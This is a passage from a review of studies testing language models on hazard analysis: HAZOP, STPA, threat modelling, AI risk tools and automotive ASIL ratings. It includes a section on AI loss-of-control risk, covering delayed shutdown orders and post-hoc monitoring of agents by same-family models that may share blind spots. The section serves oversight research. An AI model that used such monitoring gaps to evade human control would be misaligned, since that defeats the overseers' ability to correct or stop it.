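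Chemical engineers use their own method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team works section by section through a plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, valves and sensors. In each section, the team combines a quantity such as flow or pressure with a guide word such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to name a possible deviation. For each deviation, it records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards in a worksheet that can run to dozens of pages.

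Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) one such diagram and one standard prompt. The models' worksheets all scored above 86% on an F1 measure of similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

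Both figures can be right, because HAZOP worksheets repeat the same few words. "More pressure in the separator because the outlet valve fails closed" and "more pressure in the separator because the outlet valve fails open" differ by one word, but the second is wrong because an open outlet valve lowers the pressure. A measure of textual similarity gives them nearly the same score, so a high score mostly shows that the model has learnt how HAZOP worksheets are worded. Someone choosing a tool should ask its vendor which of the two quantities an advertised accuracy figure refers to.

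The Gemini model wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its validity rate was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of those were worth keeping. Cost was not an obstacle, since a Llama worksheet cost about one US cent.

Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a multi-step workflow that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They relied on experts' qualitative judgement rather than validating the rows against an industrial HAZOP, because few such worksheets are available to researchers. If the rows were valid at the same rate as those of Lee and colleagues, between 38 and 74 of the 200 would be valid. A multi-step workflow may do better than a single prompt, but an engineer who spent three minutes checking each row would still need ten hours.

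### Threats to software and networks

Security studies more often have a list of known threats to check the output against, and their results are no more encouraging. In the benchmark by Mollaeefar and colleagues, the tools did worst on expert-level threats. The prompting approach (worked examples, background knowledge supplied in advance, an assigned role) explained about as much of the difference in performance between tools as the reasoning ability of the underlying model. A company disappointed with its tool may therefore gain as much from rewriting the prompts as from buying access to a stronger model, at least for applications like the two in the study.

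*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* covers far more systems, with about 31 known threats for each. The researchers applied STRIDE with OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, using one agent in some runs and two cooperating agents in others. They conclude that the output lacks the depth and reliability of an expert's threat model but can help testers spot key risks earlier and decide where to focus.

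A smaller study, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, May 2025), shows more clearly what goes wrong. It gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar) the names of six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. This tests the models' ability to classify threats, not discover them, but an analyst who overlooks a category will also overlook the attacks in it.

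The models' average accuracy was 63% with only the question, and 71% when they also had worked examples and an internet search. A program that always answered no would score 61%, because the reference answer is no for 22 of the 36 yes-or-no decisions (six threats, each checked against six categories). That program would score zero on F1, while the models averaged 52% with only the question. The worked examples also gave away some of the answers. One described an attack that forces a connection down to weaker security, with the same categories as a nearly identical attack in the test. All five models got the test attack completely right when they had the examples but no internet search.

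The models regularly missed threats that follow from other threats. One of the six was eavesdropping on a link inside the network. In almost every answer, the models classified this only as information disclosure. The reference, which draws on documents from the telecommunications standards body 3GPP, adds spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who can read unprotected traffic may go on to impersonate someone or alter messages. The models also left out repudiation in most answers about an attacker who sits between two parts of the network and changes the data passing through. Repudiation applies because the sender can truthfully deny having sent the altered message, and nobody can establish who changed it.

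The hospital chatbot has the same problem. Someone who reads a patient's prescriptions through it could phone the pharmacist, list the drugs and pass as the patient. If the threat list stopped at "information disclosure", the hospital would encrypt the records, but nobody would have a reason to change how the pharmacist identifies callers.

Some of the errors that AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy counted are debatable. In another of the six threats, an attacker impersonates the network function that handles users' registration and movements. Every model called this spoofing, with every prompt. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy counted that answer as a mistake because they classified the threat from the point of view of the user whose data leak out, and so listed only information disclosure. Many security analysts would probably call it spoofing too, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy write that their reference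 classification may not be the only possible one.

### Generic entries, missing context, invented components and missed interactions

The errors in these studies fall into four groups, which need different remedies.

Generic entries are true of almost any system of the same kind. One of the first scenarios GPT-4o wrote for the wheel brakes was a structural failure of the wing that results in a loss of airframe integrity, which repeats a hazard from the prompt and adds an obvious cause. An unsafe control action from the same run states that the brake system does not engage automatic braking "when required". STPA calls for a context so that engineers know when braking is required, which this entry does not specify.

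*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from an MIT workshop on the method, describes a related problem. The presenters uploaded the STPA handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT's output included a claim that it had followed the handbook, but the hazards it listed were component faults, such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. An example of a hazard as STPA defines it is that the satellite cannot relay emergency calls. According to the slides, none of ChatGPT's hazards met the handbook's requirements. A list of component faults gives engineers little information beyond what they would get from an FMEA.

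When context is missing, often because the input left it out, a model can produce an entry that is right for some system but not for this one. In the 5G test, the basic question contained only the name of the threat, so it gave no indication that the reference took the user's point of view. Diemert and Weber deliberately left some assumptions out of their description of the water heater to see how ChatGPT would handle the gaps. They argue that an apparently wrong answer can be useful when it exposes an assumption that the analysts never wrote down. If the model lists a hazard that seems absurd, the team should therefore check whether the description excludes it.

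Giving the model all the available information doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave their model more context than earlier researchers had, and the extra hazards it contained from other systems ended up in the model's scenarios. In the VulnBank test, a second batch of documentation also slightly lowered coverage.

Models sometimes list parts, connections or safeguards that the system does not have. The wheel brake scenarios include an error in the aircraft's "taxiing system", although pilots steer an aircraft on the ground with its ordinary controls. It is unclear how often this happens, because Diemert and Weber count such entries under "incorrect" together with other mistakes, as do Raeisdanaei and colleagues. An engineer who knows the plant will usually spot an invented pump. An invented safeguard is more dangerous, because if a HAZOP row lists a relief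 valve that nobody has installed, the scenario looks controlled and the team may move on. Ordinary software could catch most of these errors by comparing every named component with the parts list.

The last group, missed interactions, is the hardest to deal with. ChatGPT's mistake about the inflow valve belongs here, since it treated the water's flow and temperature as separate matters. So do the follow-on threats missed in the 5G study, and Kaya and colleagues' complaint about systems thinking describes the same weakness in general terms. *ARGOS* (2026) traces part of the problem to the design of the tools. Many of them take a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and retrieve the risks usually associated with each. This cannot work well for a robot that accepts open-ended instructions, because the danger often comes from a combination, as when a robot lifts a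 pan of hot oil over a child's head. The developers propose breaking each situation down into attributes (hot, heavy, fragile, near a person) and reasoning about combinations of these. Their verdict needs some caution because they are criticizing competing tools, but it fits the results of the independent studies.

Asking a model about one command at a time makes it more likely to miss interactions, because it never has to consider two commands together. Analysts can ask about pairs instead, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A system with 20 commands has 190 pairs, and each command can be unsafe in four ways under STPA, which makes 3,040 combinations. Someone who knows the system has to choose which combinations to ask about.

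### Do newer models do better?

In the STPA results, the share of good output rises from 35% with the ChatGPT of early 2023 to about half with GPT-4 and 78% with GPT-4o. This trend is much less convincing as evidence of progress once we include the HAZOP study and consider which unit each group graded.

| Study | Model | What the graders counted | Share judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Words in answers about a water heater | 35% |
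| Charalampidou and colleagues | GPT-4 | STPA outputs | About half |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | Unsafe control actions for wheel brakes | 78% |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | Loss scenarios for wheel brakes | 98% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o and three others | HAZOP scenarios for a process plant | 19% to 37% |

The last two studies both tested GPT-4o, which scored 98% for one kind of output and at most 37% for another. The task and the strictness of the graders evidently matter more than the model's generation. A share of words also cannot be compared with a share of unsafe control actions, because a 120-word answer with one correct finding and a lot of padding would count as a success under one scheme and as mostly useless under the other.

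Comparisons of models within a single study are more reliable because the task stays the same. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two small open models on the hazards of taking electric car batteries apart with a robot's help. GPT-4.1 did best, with a hazard recall of 92%, when it could look things up in documents and a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). This suggests that a newer model helps, though the best result also depended on the added sources. In the 5G study, the five models performed about equally well overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one to recognise with every prompt that a false network slice identifier can give an attacker higher privileges, but it also selected more categories that did not apply, so its precision was lower.

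Results look better in some tests of more recent models, such as the VulnBank test by Adamov and colleagues, whose tool ran on GPT-5. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse how operators might err after a tube ruptures in a nuclear plant's steam generator, and two specialists in the method credited it with substantial knowledge of the field. But nobody ran the older models on either task, so the improvement may come from the model, the tool around it or an easier test.

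Newer models probably make fewer obvious physics errors, since they have become much better at reasoning. It is unclear whether they also miss fewer interactions. Most of the detailed results come from models released between 2023 and early 2025. The HAZOP study appeared in 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its figures are a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same diagram, since that model could do better or worse.

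To settle the matter, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same system descriptions and prompts, and have the same experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. No such series exists for hazard identification. Each group tends to choose its own system. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used portable equipment for producing water, while *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared model-written hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers in its own case studies. A common test is hard to assemble because of the shortage of industrial worksheets that Liang and Sin describe, and once published, it can end up in the training data of later models. In car safety, *SAFARI* by Wu and colleagues could serve as a shared benchmark, though HARA is only one of several methods.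 Researchers also can't include the earliest models, because OpenAI no longer offers the January 2023 version of ChatGPT.

Even within one organisation, records may be too poor for a comparison. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool. The hazards it identifies include calls to the model that the tool never logs, and outputs attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing. A company whose tool had these problems could not tell whether a better hazard list came from the new model or from a changed prompt.

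Companies can run a small comparison of their own, because they have unpublished hazard analyses that researchers lack. They can give the original system description from one finished analysis to the old and the new model with the same prompt, then ask engineers who did not write the analysis to grade both lists of hazards. One system is too few for a general conclusion, but the result would at least be about the company's own kind of plant, and the engineers could count the hazards that both models missed.

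## Do models find the risks of an AI application?

Anyone who assesses an AI system has to start by listing its uses, because it may have hundreds, and the risks depend on the use. Engineers can more or less skip this step for equipment with one purpose, such as an aircraft's wheel brakes or a separator in a process plant. An engineer who knows the plant can work out what happens when the separator's outlet valve closes. But the program that unlocks a phone when it recognises the owner's face can also pick a suspect out of a crowd, and the possible harm depends on who runs it and whose faces it reads. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example. Toxic language is an important risk when a model writes text, but checking for it would be excessive when the model only extracts names from documents.

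Many of the harms are also social, such as discrimination or the loss of a skill people no longer practise, and people disagree about how much these matter. There are few records of past failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed badly, held 649 incidents in March 2024. Developers' documentation adds little. For *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 461,000 model cards, the pages that describe models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies of another card's.

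### Listing the uses

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition. Models tend to return the best-known uses unless prompted otherwise, so the prompt named 46 domains, from education to farming. Each use had five parts: the domain, the purpose, the technical capability, the organisation that runs the system and the people it affects. For the hospital chatbot, changing only the people affected, from patients to parents who ask on behalf of a child, would bring up the misuse that the team might otherwise leave out of its description.

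GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight of them as unlikely, including the detection of plant diseases. To check coverage, the researchers collected 75 uses from 97 published papers and found 72 of them (96%) on GPT-4's list. They matched the lists loosely, counting "Detect fatigue in individuals" as found because the list included fatigue in drivers, although monitoring night nurses in a hospital raises different problems from waking a driver. GPT-4's training data probably also included much of the literature used to test it. One of the three missing uses is among the more alarming uses of the technology, a pair of smart glasses that displays the names and social media activity of the people in view.

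A better sign of the tool's value is that it listed 16 uses that a literature review would have missed, such as verifying the identities of asylum seekers and identifying illegal loggers. These uses matched none of the three million research papers that the team searched.

GPT-4 then received the EU AI Act and sorted the uses into the Act's risk classes. It labelled 10 as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk. Three compliance experts checked each label, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4's in 94.5% of cases. However, the experts saw GPT-4's label and reasons before they answered, and they agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was 0.49). The two figures are compatible if each expert accepted about 85% of the labels and they rejected different ones, because at least two of the three would then accept a label about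 94% of the time. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have defaulted to GPT-4's label. It is therefore unclear how much of the 94.5% reflects accuracy and how much reflects deference, which the study could easily have tested by asking some of the experts to classify the uses before seeing GPT-4's labels.

GPT-4's ratings were sometimes more precise than the experts'. It rated the identification of suspects in video footage as high risk, while two experts wanted to prohibit it and the third wanted to lower the rating. The Act's ban did not apply because it covers identification in real time, and this application did not work in real time.

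### Retrieving known risks

Several tools also identify the harms that a use could cause. According to Rao and colleagues, AHA! combines a language model with crowd workers to suggest what could go wrong before anyone builds or deploys a system, and Farsight supports developers who write prompts for language models. Rao and colleagues object that both tools consider the use but not the particular model. The tools would list the same risks for two image generators even if only one had been trained on pornographic images.

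RiskRAG, their own tool, takes a description of a model and retrieves the most similar models from 2,672 model cards with original risk sections, along with similar cases from the AI Incident Database. GPT-4o then rewrites this material as short risks, adapts them to the model and connects them to four likely uses supplied by ExploreGen. A risk ranks higher if it applies to more of these uses or comes from a real incident. This keeps the output close to risks that people have observed or at least written down, but it also ranks harms that have not happened yet lower.

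The researchers used the risk sections of 215 popular model cards as a reference. When RiskRAG drew on five similar cards, it found 71% of the reference risks (recall), and 32% of the risks it retrieved were in the reference (precision). With fifteen cards, recall rose to 78% and precision fell to 15%. Precision is low partly because the reference is incomplete. When Rao and colleagues inspected the results for ten of the most downloaded models, they judged most of the extra risks to be relevant and missing from the original card. The recall figure is also questionable, because it measures how well some developers' risk sections predict those of other developers, and a risk that developers generally fail to write down is absent from both.

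Rao and colleagues ran two user studies to test whether RiskRAG's reports help people. In the first, 74% of 50 developers preferred its report to the original model card. In the second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. The developers and designers named more risks and justified their choice better with RiskRAG's report than with the original cards, but the improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. The researchers deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no right choice and the study can't show whether the better justifications led to better decisions.

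With IBM's Usage Governance Advisor, the developer describes the intended use in a few sentences, and a language model uses them to fill in a compliance questionnaire. A model judge links the answers to entries in IBM's catalogue of AI risks and rates each risk as high, medium or low. The system then recommends a model, looks up its benchmark results and proposes mitigations. Daly and colleagues illustrate this with a medical chatbot, similar to the hospital's, that assesses patients' symptoms and advises them. They highlight the risk of toxic output. That can happen, but a nurse would probably worry first about unsafe advice, such as telling a patient with chest pain to lie down.

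Daly and colleagues tested two components of the system. They checked the one that extracts facts from a model's documentation against a single model card. They tested the other, which fills in the questionnaire, on 42 uses invented by a language model. It answered 81% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and 73% of the multiple-choice questions, or about 92% if the user could pick from a short list of suggestions. They report no test of the risks, severity ratings or mitigations, which are the parts a hospital would act on.

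### Can "this risk is relevant" be true or false?

All these evaluations depend on the assumption that a risk either belongs on the list or does not. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) question this in *LITMUS*. A claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice control" is about harm that could happen, and they argue that it is not true or false in the way that "the valve is closed" is. Two equally well-informed experts can disagree about it, because the answer depends on which harms they count as well as on the evidence. *LITMUS* concludes that software should collect the evidence and leave the judgement to people.

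LITMUS does this by adapting a fact-checking method. It combines a description of a use with one of 24 risk types from a list compiled at MIT to form a sentence like "this risk is a risk in this use". A language model splits the sentence into smaller claims, one for each part of the use. For the voice control, one claim is about spoken commands in general and another is about how the system interprets ordinary language. A Google search finds documents on each claim, and the software calculates the probability that they support it. If more than half of the claims have support, LITMUS reports the risk as relevant and shows its sources.

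To test this, the researchers needed examples where they already knew whether a risk applied. They took 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a neutral description of the system before the incident. No database records which risks are irrelevant to a system, so they used ChatGPT to generate 120 pairs of a system and a risk that does not apply to it. One paired unfair discrimination with a lane-changing system that reacts only to distances and speeds. The researchers ran every pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it does not, and compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

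| Wording of the claim | Assessor | Real risks recognised | Invented non-risks rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 of 200 | 88 of 120 | 0.92 |
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 of 200 | 87 of 120 | 0.91 |
| "is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 of 200 | 65 of 120 | 0.87 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 of 200 | 109 of 120 | 0.91 |

A program that called every risk relevant would score 0.77, so 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. With the positive wording, the search for evidence did not improve on the plain model. At least 41 of LITMUS's 320 verdicts changed between the two wordings, although Tirupathi and colleagues claim that it is insensitive to the wording. With the negative wording, it recognised 19 fewer real risks and rejected 22 more of the invented ones. These changes happened to offset each other, so its F1 stayed the same. For GPT-OSS-120B, at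 least 24 verdicts changed.

An incident confirms that a risk was relevant, but a claim that a risk is relevant can hardly ever be refuted, because the harm may still occur. The 120 negative examples in the test data therefore rest on ChatGPT's opinion.

The main advantage of LITMUS is that it cites real documents, which an auditor can open and disagree with. When the researchers checked 75 citations that GPT-OSS-120B had given for its answers, only a third had the title of a real paper, and fewer than a fifth had the correct author, year, venue and link.

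A cited document can be real and still give little reason to think that a risk applies to the application. In one published example, the application analyses data from a fleet of vehicles to improve operations and driver safety. LITMUS reports exposure to toxic content as a risk, with a probability of 0.98, on the grounds that AI training data from public websites often contain toxic material. The statement about training data is plausible, but it isn't about fleet management software. The default search also doesn't filter sources by quality, so news articles and company blogs can count as evidence alongside research papers.

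LITMUS made the opposite error with a description based on Zillow, the American property company that closed its home-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate. It found papers on highly accurate models of house prices and concluded that insufficient capability was not a risk. The papers' results may all have been correct for their own data, but they could not show how a model would perform when a company used it to buy houses.

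Missing evidence causes a third problem. LITMUS gives the verdict "contradicting" both when documents contradict a risk and when the search finds no conclusive evidence. Tirupathi and colleagues note that this happens with risks from several AI agents acting together, because there is little literature on them, and advise users to treat such cases as gaps in the evidence. A hospital manager who sees "contradicting" next to a risk is unlikely to realize that the evidence may be missing.

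So an evidence trail answers only part of the objection. It shows where a claim comes from, but the reader still has to decide whether the document applies to this system and whether the harm matters. Even the first question is hard to agree on. Three experts reviewed 50 of LITMUS's records and agreed only 67% of the time on whether the text was relevant to the risk, and 62% of the time on whether it supported or contradicted the claim. LITMUS matched their majority verdict on relevance in 81% of cases and on support or contradiction in 86%. Tirupathi and colleagues add that raters in Farsight's evaluation also had low agreement, because people's views of possible harm depend on their own position.

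Some of this disagreement would disappear if the claims were more specific. "Wrong doses are a risk of the hospital chatbot" is hard to refute, but the hospital can test before release whether the chatbot gives an adult dose in at least one in a hundred conversations about a child. Whether that rate is acceptable is still a value judgement, but the experts would know what they disagree about. Specific claims help less with slow social harms, such as the loss of a skill, because no test before release can measure them.

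### Hazard analysis of AI products

The tools discussed so far match a use with risks that somebody has already named. STPA, described earlier, instead starts from the losses people want to avoid. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied it to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They deliberately chose an application that looks harmless and included people it affects indirectly, such as local businesses. GPT-4o helped them list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merge the hazards into 50. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

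One of the 50 hazards is that the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The researchers say they would not have anticipated it without the systematic analysis. Others are weaker. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard, and a lack of personalised recommendations would disappoint users rather than endanger them. The team then worked out countermeasures for the lack of personalisation, the lack of monitoring and the inability to withdraw consent, but not for the trail recommendations. The example is an illustration in a position paper, which has no reference analysis and does not claim to be complete. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn developers against leaving judgements of severity to the model.

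Loss of control is a harder case. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyses a typical AI company that lets an AI agent write and change its internal code. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. No catastrophic case has occurred, so there is no incident record to search and no basis for estimating probabilities. A tool like LITMUS would therefore find little to retrieve except speculation.

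They used three methods. With the first, they examined the safety policies that AI companies publish, and found that these name somebody who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can restrict it. With STPA, they identified scenarios such as an order to shut down an agent coming too late because the warning was waiting in a queue or the decision had to pass through several people. With FRAM, they found ways harm could build up through ordinary work. For example, reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's new code by its earlier code, so any systematic bias ends up in the tests that should catch it.

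All three analyses used language models. In the STPA, one model proposed scenarios for each unsafe command and a second instance grouped them into types. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the output by hand, but they warn that using a model can skew which scenarios analysts consider and does not guarantee full coverage, so they describe their results as candidates rather than a complete list. The grouping deserves as much caution as the proposed scenarios, because a reviewer who reads only the names of the types will miss an unusual scenario if the second model puts it in a familiar type.

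Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would also have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. To measure the model's effect, researchers would therefore need to compare several teams, some working with a model and some without, and see which scenarios only one group found. Until somebody does this, a company could at least have its analysts write down their own scenarios before they see the model's.

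### When developers' models assess the developers' own risks

AI companies also use automation to produce evidence about their own systems. Carlucci and colleagues use public materials from Anthropic and OpenAI to reconstruct a typical arrangement for monitoring agents inside a company. Software flags, filters and summarises suspicious sessions, and people read a minority of them in depth. Both companies say this monitoring happens after a session ends. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that every developer works this way, and some of their details are assumptions.

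In this arrangement, sessions that people never read count as safe because the software did not flag them. If that software is a language model from the same family as the agent, it may miss the same problems the agent does. A summary can also omit the one command a reviewer needed to see.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads. Anthropic's own models rate the evidence. The ratings may be right, and no team of people could read that much work. But the index bears on how fast AI development could speed up, and an error that the models share would affect every edition. The index could then show a smooth trend and still be wrong about how much of the research Claude leads.

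Tirupathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the questions that their three experts had answered about LITMUS's records. They found its agreement with the experts satisfactory and suggest including a model among the raters, since human raters are hard to recruit. That may be reasonable for the 50 records on which they compared GPT-4o with the experts, but it would be risky for sparsely documented risks, where experts are most needed and GPT-4o has as little information as LITMUS.

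Carlucci and colleagues propose that AI companies give an outside auditor their full operational data under confidentiality and publish only aggregate figures. The auditor could then draw a random sample that includes sessions the software never flagged, and have people rate those sessions before seeing the model's assessment.

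## Do models rank and classify risks correctly?

Language models often misjudge how serious a hazard is. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues published a test in which nine models assigned safety classes to hazardous events from real car projects. The most accurate run matched the experts' class in 53% of cases. Other researchers who compared models' risk scores with those of security staff and criminologists disagree about whether models rate risks too high or too low.

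### How three ratings become an ASIL

HARA rates severity, exposure and controllability on separate numbered scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs on most trips). Controllability runs from C0 (anyone can avoid the harm) to C3 (hardly anyone can), so a high controllability class means that people have little control.

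The lookup table in ISO 26262 follows a simple pattern. If any of the three ratings is zero, the event gets QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. In all other cases the sum of the three numbers determines the ASIL:

S + E + C = 6 or less: QM; 7: A; 8: B; 9: C; 10: D

The class determines which development methods the standard recommends or requires, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

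One of the cases that Wu and colleagues discuss involves a car that is slowing down at 40 km/h as it approaches a junction. It suddenly produces drive torque that nobody asked for, while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts and the model agreed on severity and exposure but not on controllability:

| Assessor | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
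| Experts | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Model | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

One wrong rating moved the event up two classes. The researchers think the model based the rating mainly on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the distance available for braking.

The right class depends partly on the distance and partly on the strength of the torque, which the models were not told. Suppose the fault accelerates the car at 3 m/s² until the driver brakes, and the brakes then slow it at 7 m/s² (both numbers are invented). A driver who brakes after one second stops after about 27 metres. A driver who takes a second and a half stops after about 37 metres, which is too late. The engineers who rated the original case presumably knew how much torque their powertrain could produce.

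Engineers can reduce this kind of uncertainty by rating a hazard separately for each situation. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) does this for eight hazards of automated vehicles in a depot. It distinguishes speeds below 10 mph from speeds of 10 to 25 mph, and areas closed to pedestrians from areas open to them.

### 3,000 cases from the car industry

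The benchmark, SAFARI, contains 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, with the names of vehicles, projects and suppliers removed. All concern the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds, other road users and their position, and whether a driver is in the car. The researchers used 1,000 cases as the test set.

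Each model first described the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. It then rated severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. It also wrote a safety goal and estimated the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it leads to the hazardous event.

The researchers ran each of the nine models with two kinds of prompt, for a total of 18 runs. The few-shot prompt contained three solved cases similar to the new one. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same three cases and an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. Some of the models reason internally with either prompt, so the comparison measures the effect of writing out reasoning in the answer and cannot show whether reasoning itself helps.

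Two functional-safety engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. They agreed far more often than the experts in the studies described earlier. However, they seem to have started from the original workshops' ratings, and two teams that rated the cases without seeing earlier ratings would probably agree less often.

### More accurate on average, worse on the serious cases

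The best macro-F1 for the ASIL, the score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, was 0.261 out of 1. GPT-5.5 achieved it with the few-shot prompt. The best plain accuracy, 0.533, belongs to a different model with the other prompt. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Macro-F1, few-shot | Macro-F1, chain-of-thought | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, chain-of-thought |
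|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 0.415 | 0.214 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 0.387 | 0.446 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.238 | 0.155 | 0.359 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.533 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.140 |

With chain-of-thought prompts, macro-F1 fell for seven of the nine models, but accuracy rose for at least six, probably because the models assigned QM more often. QM is common in the data, so a model that overuses it will often be right but will miss events that need a safety class.

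Wu and colleagues found that, of the events experts had put in classes A to C, models wrongly assigned 14.9% to QM (no special safety measures needed) with few-shot prompts and 41.0% with chain-of-thought prompts. For class C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Engineers who accepted the chain-of-thought ratings would therefore take no special safety measures for about two in five of the most serious events.

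It is unclear why written reasoning has this effect. A model that spells out a chain of events may generate more ways the events could end harmlessly. It may also describe the situation in so much detail that the situation seems rare, which would lower the exposure rating. However, chain-of-thought prompts improved estimates of the fault tolerant time interval for eight of the nine models, so they may suit calculations better than classification.

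Whether 0.533 is a good accuracy depends on how many of the test cases are QM. If 60% were, a program that always answered QM would have an accuracy of 0.60 and beat every model, although its macro-F1 would be only 0.19. Macro-F1 may also be misleading, because none of the reference cases is in class D. Common software for computing macro-F1 averages over every class that appears in either the references or the predictions. If the researchers used such software with its default settings, every model that ever predicted D received a zero for that class. GPT-5.5's average over the four classes that do occur would then be 0.326 instead of 0.261, which is still poor.

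Neither measure accounts for the size or direction of an error. Rating a class C event as B counts as one mistake, and so does rating it as QM. The share of serious events that a model rates as QM is probably the most useful number in the paper for a safety engineer.

Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings, with a best macro-F1 of 0.216. When models wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought), none scored above 0.082, which is worse than always choosing the most common class. That strategy would score at least 0.10, because the most common of the four classes must cover at least a quarter of the cases.

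The best macro-F1 for severity was much higher, at 0.514. In March 2025, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* questioned whether models can reason about things like severity. The SAFARI results support that scepticism more for controllability than for severity. How badly a person is hurt depends largely on the speed and on who is hit, which are both given in the scenario. Whether the driver can prevent the collision depends on how distance, speed, road surface and reaction time interact.

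### A simple rule as a competitor

Wu and colleagues also wrote a program that rates each event with a few fixed rules. Severity is S3 whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist. Otherwise it is S3 if the difference in speed is at least 30 km/h and S2 if it is between 15 and 30 km/h. Exposure is E4 on urban roads and highways and E3 in car parks, and drops by one class in bad weather or poor visibility. Controllability is C2 if nobody is driving or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise.

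The program beat 12 of the 18 runs on severity, 13 on controllability and 5 on the ASIL, but lost to all 18 on exposure.

The models' poor result is mostly due to the chain-of-thought prompts. All nine chain-of-thought runs scored below the rule-based program on both severity and controllability. With few-shot prompts, six of the nine models scored above the program on severity, five on controllability and seven on the ASIL. A company that uses few-shot prompts with a good model can therefore expect to do slightly better than the program. GPT-5.5 scored 0.261 on the ASIL, and the program scored 0.171.

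The rules also fail on the junction example. If 33 metres is outside the safe distance, the program assigns C0 because a driver is present, and so rates the event QM whatever its exposure. The experts assigned B and the model assigned D. The program's advantage is that an engineer can quickly find and change the faulty rule.

The models received three similar cases with their answers, so some of their correct ratings may come from copying. A stronger baseline would be a program that finds the most similar solved case and copies its ratings. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the models' own judgement added.

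### How plausible are the models' descriptions?

Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible hazard narratives but are weak at classifying risk. Their scores support only part of this conclusion. A model judge, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each description with the experts' version and marked it from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1. With few-shot prompts, every model scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk, which was easy because the input already names the other road user. The best score for the logic of the hazardous event, meaning the causal chain and its fit with the scenario, was 0.200, or 1.8 on the original scale if the lowest mark counts as 0.

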